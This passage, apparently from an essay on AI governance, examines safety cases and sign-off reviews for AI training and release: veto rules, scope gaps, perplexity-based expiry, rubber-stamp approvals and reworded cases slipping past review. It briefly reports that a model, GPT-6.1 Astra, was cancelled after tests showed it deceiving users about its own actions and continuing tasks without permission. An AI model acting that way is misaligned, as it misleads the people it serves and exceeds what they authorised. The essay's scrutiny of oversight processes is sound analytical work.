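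A veto lets each leader stop a run, but it does not by itself require any of them to declare the run safe. Rockwell's doubts about the ice did not stop the *Challenger* launch under a process that let launches proceed unless someone clearly objected. OpenAI could avoid this problem by requiring each leader to sign a statement that the run is safe.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model could therefore have an excellent safety case for training in a sandbox but none for reading customers' email. An executive who later heard that the model "has a safety case" would need to ask what the case covered.

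In November, OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". Two months earlier it had called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the newer phrase doesn't show how close these documents come to that standard.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A sign-off that expires only when perplexity improves could therefore stay in force after a model has become much more capable,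 so expiry triggers need to cover changes in tools and methods as well as scores.

### Paperwork and wanted conclusions

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought OpenAI's guidelines might not be enough, but that if the company fully implemented "the real versions" of them, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today". The word "real" implies a reasonable worry that the company might follow the guidelines only on paper. The Nimrod's reviewers signed off a safety case without asking how many hazards were still open. The DeepMind reviewers also warn that a safety case builds understanding only if the organisation doesn't treat it as a "compliance deliverable".

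One way to detect empty paperwork is to check how often sign-off reviews end in rejection. If 5% of proposed releases deserve rejection, a careful process has about a 0.6% chance of approving 100 in a row. The board of a company with 100 straight approvals should find out whether its proposals are unusually safe or its sign-off form isn't working.

OpenAI has shown that bad test results can stop a release. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about its own actions and sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission. But the cancellation is not evidence that safety cases work, because OpenAI announced its guidelines at about the same time and they cover training.

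Good reviews also take time. Six people spent about one day a week for three months on just one round of reviewing DeepMind's case. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a review of that length would have ended long after the release. The reviewers think they could have rejected DeepMind's case much earlier if they had worked closely with the company, because they found some of the gaps almost immediately. A short form that requires a model version, a user group and an expiry date could expose such gaps before anyone starts a long review.

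Another objection is that a skilled author can argue for almost any conclusion. Barrett and colleagues call the result "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent because its authors have left out awkward facts or played down dissent. They suggest asking whether the case works only because someone has drawn the system's boundary too narrowly.

The RobotCorp trial shows how hard it can be to judge a revised case. The team couldn't justify its original proposal, so it changed the definition of the system, the controls and the decision until it had a case that could work. That is good engineering if the company actually adds the controls and postpones deployment, but if only the document changes, the team has just found wording that the reviewers will accept.

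Repeated attempts make it easier for a flawed case to pass review. If reviewers catch a fatal flaw 80% of the time, a flawed case has a 20% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the team rewords the case after each rejection without fixing the flaw, and fresh reviewers read each version, the chance that one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A sign-off should therefore record earlier rejections and what the team changed in response. A dissent report helps for the same reason, provided its author sees the rejected versions and the releasing party reads it alongside the case.
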